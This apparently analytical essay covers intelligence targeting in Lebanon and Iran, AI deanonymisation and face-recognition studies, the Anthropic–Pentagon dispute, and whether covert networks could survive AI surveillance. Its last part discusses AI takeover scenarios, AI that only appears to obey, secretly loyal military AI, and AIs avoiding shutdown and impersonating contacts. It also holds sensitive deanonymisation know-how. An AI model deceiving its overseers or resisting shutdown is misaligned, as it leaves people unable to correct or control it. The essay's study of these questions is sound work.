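At about 3.30 p.m. on 17 September, thousands of pagers across Lebanon and Syria rang or vibrated and then exploded. Their owners were at home, in shops, in cars and on the street. The next day hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded.

Barlaman Today (2024) reported an early count from Lebanon's health minister, and The New Arab reported the ministry's later one. A group of UN experts gave separate figures in a statement published by OHCHR (2024), the UN human rights office. So did Türk, the head of that office, in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*, and Amnesty International.

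| Source | Killed | Injured | Civilians identified among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlaman Today | 37 (12 on the first day, 25 on the second) | 2,931 | |
| The New Arab | 42 (12 and 30) | Over 2,750 on the first day alone | Two children and two health workers, on the first day |
| OHCHR | At least 32 | 3,250 | A boy, a girl and medical staff |
| Türk | At least 37 | Over 3,400 | Two children |
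| Amnesty International | At least 37 | Over 2,931 | At least four |

According to the minister's early figures, the pagers killed about one in 200 of the people they hurt, and the walkie-talkies killed about one in 25. Many survivors had disabling wounds, including around 500 with severe eye injuries.

L'Orient Today (2024) identified the twelve people killed on the first day as eight Hezbollah fighters and four civilians. Later counts found at least 12 civilians among the 42 dead. The number of civilians among the injured is much less certain, because most arrived at hospital in ordinary clothes and nobody recorded whether they belonged to Hezbollah. Officials told The Washington Post that the attacks had killed or maimed as many as 3,000 Hezbollah members, most of them away from the front line. An unnamed Hezbollah official said 1,500 fighters were out of action. Both figures could be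 right if many of the injured members were not fighters or soon recovered.

### The dispute over legality

Türk told the UN Security Council that the laws of war prohibit booby traps disguised as harmless portable objects. *UN condemns Lebanon device blasts as violation of international law* reports that he also called violence intended to spread terror among civilians a war crime. Amnesty International argued that the attacks were indiscriminate because their planners could not know who would be near each device or whether only fighters had been given one.

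Israel at first denied involvement, but Netanyahu acknowledged it about two months later, L'Orient Today reports. The agents who spoke to 60 Minutes said Mossad tested the pagers on dummies so that they would hurt only the person holding them, and quoted high prices to deter other buyers. These precautions support the argument that the attack was unusually precise, since an air strike on the same number of people would have killed far more bystanders.

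A weapon that hurts only its holder is precise only if the holder is a lawful target. Hezbollah runs hospitals and sits in parliament, and it said the pagers belonged to "employees of various Hezbollah units and institutions" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2024). A nurse or clerk who takes no part in the fighting is a civilian under the laws of war, even if Hezbollah pays their salary. Like the CIA in its signature strikes, Israel did not confirm who each person was, and it has not published evidence of how many of the owners were fighters.

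Thirteen Lebanese victims sued the Taiwanese company that owned the pager brand. A court in Taiwan dismissed the case in early 2026 because the victims' papers did not meet local requirements, so it did not rule on the attack.

### How Israel found Nasrallah

The campaign against Hezbollah's commanders began long before the pagers exploded. USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah* links Israel to the deaths of at least 48 senior commanders and more than 430 other members between 8 October 2023 and 17 September 2024. On 20 September an air strike on a building in Beirut killed Ibrahim Aqil and other commanders of the Radwan Force, Hezbollah's elite unit. The strike killed at least 45 people, 16 of them Hezbollah militants. On 27 September Israeli aircraft dropped more than 80 bombs on an underground headquarters beneath residential buildings in Beirut's southern suburbs, killing Nasrallah.

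Israel had been preparing for this since its 2006 war with Hezbollah. After that war it had files on just under 200 leaders, weapons stores and missile sites. By September 2024 it had files on tens of thousands of targets. In 2012 Unit 8200 stole a large collection of data, including information on the leaders' secret hideouts. The Jerusalem Post reports that people recruited by Israel planted listening devices in Hezbollah's bunkers, and that Israel tracked one commander's meetings with his four mistresses.

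In an interview summarised in Naharnet's *Israeli report* (2026), an Israeli colonel said that Israel had known the locations of Nasrallah's apartments, his wife's home and his emergency shelters. He said Nasrallah sometimes stayed in an eighth-floor penthouse, contrary to the common belief that he lived underground. The colonel also claimed, though this can no longer be tested, that Israel could have killed Nasrallah in any of his bunkers.

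If Israel had known for years where Nasrallah was, his long survival is little evidence of how well he hid. The Washington Post's sources say Israel left him alone because it expected his death to start a war. This also complicates studies of removing leaders, because a failure to kill a leader may reflect a political choice. Nasrallah seems to have counted on Israel's restraint. On the day he died, his aides urged him to move somewhere safer, but he believed Israel did not want a full-scale war.

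Secrecy within Hezbollah made the losses worse. Each commander kept what he knew about weapons stores, routes and contacts largely to himself. When Israel killed a commander, his replacement did not always receive that information, and sometimes a whole network of contacts was lost. A Lebanese cleric said that Israel, through its drones, came to know more about some units than their new commanders did.

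### What was left of Hezbollah

Israel had killed about 10,000 Hezbollah members by September 2026, according to *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat* (Beeri, 2026), an assessment from the Alma Center, an Israeli institute that studies the northern border. Beeri thinks that fewer than 40,000 regulars remain, plus tens of thousands of reservists. If there are 30,000 reservists and Hezbollah has replaced none of its dead, it began with about 80,000 members and lost one in eight over nearly three years, or about 0.4% a month. But almost all of its top leaders died. Israeli assessments that a third to a half of Hezbollah's operational manpower was "put out of action" presumably include the wounded and exclude most reservists.

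It is hard to know how much of this damage came from the pagers, because several events that followed would each have hurt Hezbollah badly. Sarit Zehavi, founder of the Alma Center, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Did the pager operation change the Middle East?* that the attack hurt morale and removed skilled people whom Hezbollah needed for an invasion of Israel. But within ten days of the attack Israel had also bombed Hezbollah's headquarters and killed its leader, and Israel launched a ground invasion on 1 October. In December the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria deprived Hezbollah of its main regional ally.

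A ceasefire began on 27 November 2024, though Israel kept striking almost daily. Hezbollah could still go to war, and on 2 March 2026, two days after American and Israeli forces attacked Iran, it fired on Israel for the first time since the ceasefire. UN peacekeepers counted more than 210 missiles in the first few days. Israel invaded southern Lebanon again, and fighting in the town of Khiam lasted from early March until late May. Hezbollah lost most of the battles, although it drove Israeli troops back from the village of Haddatha in May. Israeli strikes killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon, including civilians, and the fighting forced over a million from their homes. American mediation brought a truce in June, but Israeli troops still hold parts of the south, and strikes continue.

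According to Beeri, Hezbollah's plans to seize northern Israel and to fire thousands of rockets are both finished, and it probably has fewer than 15,000 rockets left. It is turning to guerrilla warfare, with small cells, dispersed rocket fire and drones, though it lacks skilled drone operators. Smaller units give Israel fewer large targets, but they make an invasion of northern Israel much harder to organise.

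Assessments of Hezbollah's recovery that autumn conflicted. In The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah rebuilding military capabilities in Beirut, Lebanon*, published on 22 October, an Israeli security official said the group was rebuilding in Beirut and Tyre as well as in the south. According to the same article, Hezbollah could sustain several months of fighting. The newspaper's *Hezbollah preparing for war with Israel, upgrading explosive drones* reports that the group had used the ceasefire to prepare for a possible wider war.

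Five days after the Israeli official's comments, a senior Lebanese security source called such claims deliberately exaggerated and said Hezbollah was only fortifying its remaining defensive positions, according to Naharnet's *Hezbollah rebuilding defensive, not offensive, capabilities* (2026). Naharnet's *Hezbollah has restored '50% of its capabilities'* (2026) reports that unnamed American sources said in late November that the group had regained half of its strength. It does not explain how they measured this.

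Both governments have reasons to slant their accounts. Israel wants the Lebanese army to do more to disarm Hezbollah and is preparing for another war, while Lebanese officials want to avoid giving Israel grounds for one. Both sides describe a group that is much weaker than in 2023 but still armed and organised, so their disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Whether a bunker north of the Litani River is defensive depends largely on what Hezbollah plans to do next.

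### How Israel tracked Khamenei

The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 is the best-reported recent case of large-scale data fusion. The main account, a Financial Times investigation, relies mostly on unnamed sources, including current and former Israeli intelligence officials. *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (The News, 2026) summarises it at length.

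Two of them said that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the pictures to servers in Israel. One camera near Khamenei's compound showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked their own cars. Software added each guard's address, working hours and route to work to his file, along with the most useful detail, the official he usually protected. Even if Khamenei stayed out of sight, the cameras could record his guards travelling to work. Iran's security forces had used street cameras to trace protesters only weeks before, and Israel could use similar cameras to watch the state's own staff.

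The guards' movements could indicate where their employer was. Suppose Khamenei is at the office half the time and has ten regular guards, each of whom turns up on 90% of the days he is there and 30% of other days. If eight of the ten arrive one morning, the chance that he is there rises from 50% to about 99%, provided the guards' movements are independent. In reality they work in shifts and arrive together, so eight guards may provide little more evidence than two or three. They might also turn up for a meeting he has decided to skip.

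Israel combined the camera footage with data from hundreds of other sources, including Tehran's mobile phone networks. It also used social network analysis, which maps the links between people to find those who matter more than their titles suggest. For example, an adviser with no formal command might connect several generals who seldom speak to one another. One person familiar with the method said Israel used it to pick new people to watch and kill.

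On the morning of the attack, cameras and phone data indicated that senior officials were on their way to a meeting with Khamenei. The CIA had firmer evidence from a human source, who confirmed that the meeting was going ahead, according to the same two people. Israel's rules required two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that the target was there. Israel then disrupted about a dozen mobile phone masts nearby so that Khamenei's guards could not receive a warning, and its aircraft fired as many as 30 missiles or bombs at the compound.

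The human source makes it hard to judge how much the fusion achieved. The cameras may have revealed the opportunity and the source only confirmed it, or the source alone may have been enough. Officials also have reasons to talk about the cameras, because stories of total surveillance frighten Iran's remaining leaders and may draw attention away from an informer who is still in place. CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei* and Uren's *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026) both repeat the Financial Times's account of the cameras, so neither independently confirms it.

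### Why Khamenei was easier to find than an insurgent

Khamenei had a known office, official guards with regular shifts and a government to run. The Financial Times says he did not live in hiding, though CTech mentions reports that he had been staying in a bunker with his family since the war of June 2025. Both accounts could be true if he slept underground and went to his office for meetings. One person interviewed said that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers, so the attack depended on catching him above ground. Yahya Sinwar, who had no official guards driving to work past traffic cameras, survived for a year in a much smaller area.

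The attackers also struck before Iran's leaders had changed their habits. Israeli and American planners expected the leaders to be much harder to find once the war began. Uren argues that records of people's routines lose much of their value once bombing starts, because people abandon those routines. Iran also shut down the internet about four hours into the attack, which could have cut off other sources of intelligence. Surveillance still had some use, however. On 17 March, more than two weeks into the war, an Israeli strike in Tehran killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

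The Iranian state survived the loss of its leader. A temporary council took over the day after Khamenei died, and on 8 March a body of senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran kept fighting until a ceasefire in April, and its police kept pursuing protesters. A state has laws of succession, salaried officials and an army, so its survival is weak evidence that a small covert network could survive a similar loss.

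## What AI has changed in surveillance, 2023 to 2026

Israel needed software to compile files on Khamenei's guards from Tehran's traffic camera footage, because a large city's cameras record more video than people can watch. Moscow's 200,000 cameras, for example, record 4.8 million hours of footage a day. Watching it all live, with one person per screen, would take 600,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

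Intelligence services had the same trouble with calls and documents. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages suggesting that something important would happen the next day, but did not translate them until 12 September.

Since about 2023, AI models have taken over much of the initial review of footage and communications. An officer can describe a white van with a dented door, and software will rank the clips that seem to match. Speech models transcribe calls, and language models translate them and flag those a linguist should review. Face recognition has become more accurate on blurred or angled images. Language models can assess whether two records describe the same person even if they share no name or number. They can also condense thousands of messages into a page about someone's job, habits and contacts.

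Outside researchers have measured record linkage and face recognition in detail, but the public mostly has to rely on what vendors and agencies choose to report about video search and the translation of noisy calls in local dialects.

### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

In 2008 two computer scientists showed that a few film ratings could identify people in supposedly anonymous data from Netflix. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the experiment with AI models, giving them a few of one person's ratings, with errors added, and asking them to find that person among 1,000 users. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older purpose-built method. Another model, Claude 4.5, did no better than the older method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method both succeeded about 99% of the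 time, so GPT-5's advantage was greatest when data was sparse.

Ko and colleagues also gave an AI agent 40 search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006. The agent used public web pages to link ten of them to real people. The researchers had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so a random sample would probably have produced fewer matches. In a separate test with constructed records, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the researchers had asked it only for ordinary analysis.

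Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to professional profiles under their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt took minutes and cost one to four dollars, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

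At that price, an agency could examine a million accounts for one to four million dollars. If the same success rate held, it would get about 743,000 names, of which 74,000 would be wrong. Checking each name for an hour would take about 400 investigators a year. The bottleneck would then be checking leads and acting on them.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 professional profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000. When they set the system to make one wrong match in a hundred, it found 45% of the right accounts, while a method adapted from the Netflix work found 0.1%. People who said more were easier to find. In a test on film discussions, the system matched 48% of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in two places, but only 3% of those who had mentioned one.

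Lermen and colleagues also estimate that their approach would work when almost no accounts have a match. If only one account in 10,000 had a match, they think it could still find 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct. This estimate goes beyond their data. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine, so to be 90% correct it could give only one wrong answer for the other 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts that had no match. Even if none produced an error, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 600 wrong answers in a million.

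*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether 15 AI systems could identify people from 822 interviews. A model wrote the interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the correct answers were known. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people. When the person's name appeared in a search result, the systems got the right answer 91% of the time, but no system found the name for more than 53% of the interviews.

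Wen and Li had earlier tried 1,250 real interviews about work that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They could verify only 43 matches, and they created the fictional interviews because the real ones had no answer key.

| Experiment | People tested | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum users who had published their real names | 67% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who had discussed their past research | 27%, judged by hand |
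| Wen and Li | 822 fictional interviews based on people with web pages | Up to 48% |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 3.4%, judged by hand |

Much of the difference between 67% and 3.4% is probably due to how much the people had already revealed online. Wen and Li also used a small model on the real interviews, so a stronger model might find more. None of these experiments tested people who were trying hard to hide, and a member of a covert network who posts little would presumably be harder to identify than a talkative forum user.

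But the systems are improving quickly. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in 143 of the fictional interviews that at least one system had solved. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%. The comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat, because GPT-4.1 Mini was never OpenAI's strongest model. Using software to mask names and places in the same interviews gave little protection, as at least one system still identified the person in 85% of them.

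### Face recognition in tests and on the street

Independent tests of face recognition go back much further. The trade magazine Machine Design reported that in 2018 the US standards institute, NIST, tested software on 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, and 0.2% of searches failed. NIST now tests searches against galleries of 12 million people. The supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it came first in most of the latest tests and that its errors on visa and border photographs were more than 40% lower than in 2025. A 40% drop could be from 1% to 0.6%, or from 0.1% to 0.06%, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many people the software still misses.

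Faces are harder to recognise on street cameras, because people look away and the light changes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test for British police, using footage of 401 people who agreed to walk past cameras in London. With a watch list of 18,000 photographs, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the time and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 other faces. The recognition rate ranged from 84% in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

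False alerts become more common as the watch list grows. The National Physical Laboratory calculated a rate of one false alert per 57,000 passers-by for a list of 1,800 photographs. By the same arithmetic, a list of 1.8 million would produce a false alert for about one passer-by in 57. Police could prevent this by requiring a closer match, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

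University of Cambridge researchers found a much lower recognition rate when 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the cameras recognised only about half of the people on the watch list. False matches were very rare. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge one. The force stopped using the cameras while it investigated, and later started using them again.

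Cameras that each miss half of their targets could still catch most people who pass several of them. If the cameras' errors were independent, someone who passed five would have about a 3% chance of avoiding them all. But if the police have only a poor photograph of someone, every camera may fail to recognize that person for the same reason.

Results from live deployments of facial recognition vary widely. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, gives the number of correct alerts in London. The Metropolitan Police reported on fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The campaign group Big Brother Watch provides the railway figures in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Rimmer's *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich* (2026) and Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) cover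 two trials in Norwich. Biometric Update summarised Home Office data from the Welsh port of Holyhead.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Matches or arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,067 correct alerts, 962 arrests | 10 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Over 170 arrests | 1 |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | None | 1 |
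| Norwich, March 2026 | Over 50,000 | 2 matches | Not given |
| Norwich, November 2026 | Over 7,000 | None | Not given |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | About 7,500 | 1 arrest | 0 |

A trial with no matches might mean that no wanted people walked past or that the cameras missed those who did. The London results also depend on how many wanted people passed the cameras. About one passer-by in 1,500 set off a correct alert. If only ten people on the list had been among the three million, the same ten false alerts would have made up at least half of all alerts.

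Police and vendors also make claims that these counts cannot support. The Metropolitan Police says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's claim that its software scanned 353,000 faces after the pause and led to 57 arrests without a false match. That count leaves out wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, the problem the Cambridge researchers had found.

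### Shared errors, forgeries and misplaced trust

An agency might use a second AI model to check the first, but both may make the same mistakes because models are trained on much of the same material. Models can also look for evidence to support a guess. In Wen and Li's tests, two of the best systems often named the right person from memory and only then searched for that name. If the first guess is wrong, the search may turn up details that seem to fit, as happened when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid bombing. When the right name was in the search results but the system settled on someone else, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time.

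Forged evidence is also becoming harder to spot. Wen and Li asked 30 people to judge whether interviews were real or written by AI. The participants were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Software that reads everything will also read forgeries, which someone could use to incriminate an innocent person. When the researchers planted false details in interviews, several AI systems classified the inconsistencies as transcription errors and kept the same suspect.

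Police forces say officers review every facial recognition alert before acting, but people are not very good at comparing faces. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people judging whether two photographs showed the same person were wrong in up to 32.5% and 34% of cases. Review does stop some mistakes; the BBC reported that officers left alone four of the ten people wrongly flagged in London.

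Other officers have acted on bad alerts. Police in Southampton wrongly stopped a man after a face recognition error, according to a local report listed in Crow's Nest's *Kent Police deployed facial recognition vans* (2026). The same bulletin lists a US report about police who treat number-plate reader alerts as fact, although the manufacturer calls them leads. Officers in Brookfield, Wisconsin, held someone at gunpoint.

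### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon have gone to court after disagreeing over who decides how the US military may use AI. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use its model, Claude, but its contracts banned lethal autonomous warfare and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

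The argument for Anthropic's ban is that existing law alone may be too weak a limit. Legislators wrote much of that law when no agency could read everything it held. An agency may lawfully hold millions of public posts or location records, and AI can now connect them to named people for a few dollars each. A limit of "any lawful use" could therefore allow surveillance that a shortage of analysts used to prevent.

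The argument for the Pentagon's position is that legislators, judges and elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, because a private company does not answer to the public in the same way. Commanders who rely on a model also need to know that the supplier won't restrict it during an operation. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

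On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

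The appeals ruling concerns whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, so it leaves open how much AI surveillance of Americans the law permits. Even a victory for Anthropic would have a limited effect on surveillance. The ban covers only Americans, so it would not protect members of a covert network abroad. A government could also use a different model. Two of the five best systems in Wen and Li's tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, can be downloaded for free and run without the developer's supervision.

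## Could a covert network survive an AI with superhuman data fusion?

Current AI models speed up the search for suspects but leave much of the checking and all of the arrests to people. Some researchers expect far stronger systems that could combine phone records, camera footage, bank data and messages better than any team of human analysts. No covert network has faced such a system, so the historical cases can test only parts of the argument about whether a network would survive.

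The opponent might be a human regime that uses the AI, or an AI that has itself taken control. A regime has rulers who grow old and quarrel, and it usually needs taxpayers and soldiers, which an AI in control might not need. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and notes that there is extensive work on preventing such incidents but very little on what to do after they happen.

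A regime that relied on AI could also lose control to it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might seize power with AI that only appeared to obey it, and later lose that power to the AI.

### The argument that resistance would fail

The argument has five premises:

- Nearly everyone leaves data about where they go and whom they know.
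- The AI can link that data to the right people.
- It makes few enough mistakes that its results are worth acting on.
- It can act faster than a network can recruit.
- It needs no human enforcers who might refuse to act.

If all five are true, a network will lose members faster than it can replace them. A regime might succeed even if one is false. In Xinjiang, police detained so many people on weak grounds that they didn't need an accurate system.

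Most of the manhunts support the claim that nearly everyone leaves data. Bin Laden had no phone or internet connection, but his courier used phones, and in Xinjiang giving up a phone could prompt a visit from an official. The best counterexample is Hamas, which hid most of its tunnels from Israel. The online essay *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that always knows what people are planning because it hacks their smartphones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world and make sense of all electronic communications. Neither essay demonstrates its claim, and a hacked phone reveals little about a conversation held far from any device.

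AI is good at linking data to people who have published a lot about themselves, but there is much less evidence about how well it does this for people who are trying to hide. Amodei suggests that an AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who never say so. Such a list would be a poor guide to who belongs to a covert network. Suppose that 30% of a country's ten million people disapprove of the government and that 1,000 of them belong to a resistance group. A perfect list of dissenters would contain three million people, and only one in 3,000 would be a member of the group.

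The AI would have to be extremely accurate to pick out so few people. To find 900 of those 1,000 members with no more than 900 false alarms, it could wrongly flag at most about one person in 11,000. In its slides, the NSA claimed a similar rate for the refined version of SKYNET, which was meant to find only half of the couriers. A stronger AI could investigate every lead itself with few resources, though its checks might repeat the original errors.

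Fast action has damaged networks without always destroying them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived McChrystal's raids, and Hamas replaced most of the fighters it lost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, suggests that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. That would stop networks from recruiting in the first place. In Xinjiang, the closest real case, the state relied on mass detention rather than accurate prediction.

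### Enforcers who might refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) starts from the theory that leaders stay in power by rewarding the coalition that supports them. A leader who could repress people cheaply, without a large human police force, would have less reason to reward that coalition.

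According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, human security forces limit a government because they can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow a government that harms the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do. Amodei also argues that autocrats can do only what their enforcers are willing to carry out, and that AI would remove this limit.

Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973 as an example of refusal. The US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon, though the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. They also note that soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. But a coup can succeed with very few soldiers if the rest do nothing. Sixty troops were enough in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. A ruler might therefore need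 to automate only a small part of an army.

Human enforcers did little to restrain repression in the cases covered here. Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters in two nights, and Xinjiang recruited all the police it needed. Enforcers still limited repression in smaller ways, as some officials in Xinjiang faked their checks and insiders leaked police files. Automation would make both less common. If each employee had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking secrets in a given year, an agency with 100,000 staff could expect ten leaks a year, while one with 100 staff could expect one a century.

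*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that such systems could break the law or undermine the regime, and that "machine loyalty" will be "no loyalty at all". The paper treats efforts to secure that loyalty as futile, a prediction nobody can yet confirm. Even if it is right, an AI that betrays a dictator would not necessarily help the resistance. Davidson and colleagues worry that a company executive could make military AI secretly loyal to himself, which would replace one ruler with another.

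Automation could also weaken strikes and other open resistance. Iran could not punish every woman who refused to wear the hijab. A state can seldom imprison most of its workers either, because it needs their labor, but Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes might achieve nothing once AI could do the strikers' jobs. They present scenarios rather than evidence, and say that this would take AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025.

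### How fast a network could shrink

A simple model shows how strongly a network's survival depends on the risk of capture and the rate of recruitment. The network starts with 100 members. Each month, every member has the same independent chance of being detected. Detection always leads to capture, and captured members expose nobody. The remaining members then recruit at a fixed rate. Recruits face the same risk from the next month, and members leave only through capture. The network can no longer act once it has fewer than ten members. The results are averages.

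| Monthly risk of detection | Monthly recruits per 100 remaining members | Members after a year | Time until fewer than 10 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 112 | Never (the network grows) |
| 2% | 0 | 78 | 9.5 years |
| 5% | 2 | 69 | 6 years |
| 10% | 1 | 32 | 2 years |
| 20% | 3 | 10 | 12 months |
| 20% | 0 | 7 | 11 months |

At a 2% risk, recruitment determines whether the network grows or slowly disappears. At 20%, recruiting three people a month for every 100 members adds only about a month to the network's life. To keep the network the same size, every 100 remaining members would have to recruit 25 people a month, compared with about two at a 2% risk.

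Such fast recruitment would expose the network to informers. A network of 100 people that lost 20 a month would need 20 recruits a month to replace them. If 2% of recruits were informers, the network would have a 33% chance of admitting at least one in any month, and a 99% chance over a year.

The 20% figure is a severe assumption, because it would place an ordinary member of the imagined network in more danger than the heads of Hamas's military wing have been. Earlier estimates put the monthly risk of death at about 12% for those leaders and just over 2% for the Hamas attackers who returned to Gaza.

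Changing the assumptions could make the outcome better or worse for the network. If each capture led to an average of 0.5 more, and those led to others at the same rate, each detection would remove an average of two members. A 10% risk of detection would then do roughly as much damage as 20% does in the table. But some people are harder to find than others. If 90 members faced a 20% risk and the other ten only 2%, then without recruitment about 14 would be left after a year instead of seven. More than half of them would come from the ten hard-to-find members, who might also be the least active.

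A better structure might slow these losses, but it could not prevent them. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model that rates a network by multiplying two scores, one for how easily information moves through it and one for how much of it stays hidden after a capture. The best structure connects everyone to everyone if the opponent seldom traces links, but if the opponent traces nearly all of them, it is a star, in which each member knows only one central person. Capturing an ordinary member of a star exposes only the person at the centre, but the model does not include later captures. An opponent that also captured the central person could find everyone else.

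### Gaps in the AI's knowledge and reach

The model assumes that the AI can observe every member, but some people and places produce very little data. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, thinks humanity's dispersal would also help it survive a hostile AI. His team studied whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

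*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. This is a fair criticism of using extinction as the test, but the example is weaker than it seems, because the German army had already invaded and Dutch resistance continued underground until Allied armies arrived. The reply also concedes that AI takeover scenarios are speculative.

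A network might also deceive the AI by exploiting its assumptions, as Hamas did when it encouraged Israel's belief that it wanted calm. This depends on knowing what the opponent believes. Hamas could follow Israeli politics and see how the army reacted, but a covert network might have no idea how an AI reached its conclusions or when those conclusions changed. The AI could also deceive the network, as the Germans deceived SOE in the Englandspiel. It could impersonate thousands of trusted contacts at once, so members could not be sure of anyone they had not met in person.

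False or stolen data could also weaken the AI. Some Afghans escaped notice because they had given a false profession years before the Taliban came to power, and Israel used Tehran's traffic cameras against the government that owned them. But an AI that compared many independent records would catch some falsehoods. Corrupted data can also lead a regime to arrest more innocent people while the network's members remain at risk.

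Finding people is also only part of the task, as the Germans learned with the Soviet partisans. Vermeer argues that an AI trying to wipe out humanity would have to control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide its actions, and keep running without human support. An AI might need less than this just to suppress resistance, but as long as it depended on people to repair power stations and deliver parts, they could stop work or sabotage it.

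The main reply is that AIs could become numerous and acquire machines or human helpers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year with the computing power used to train it. If 300 million of them only watched people, there would be one for every 27 people on Earth, close to the ratio in Xinjiang, where there was about one official visiting homes for every 25 residents.

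Those copies could read messages, but they would need people or machines to use physical force. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit or threaten people, or take over robots and military equipment. He calls his account of how AIs could avoid being shut down "necessarily speculative", and he assumes they would work together against humanity.

Robots might eventually do the work of police. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1. Running 100,000 of them day and night would cost about $16 billion a year at $18 an hour and $0.9 billion at $1. The price matters only if robots can search a building or make an arrest as well as a police officer, which would require much better technology.

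### Defenders with AI of their own

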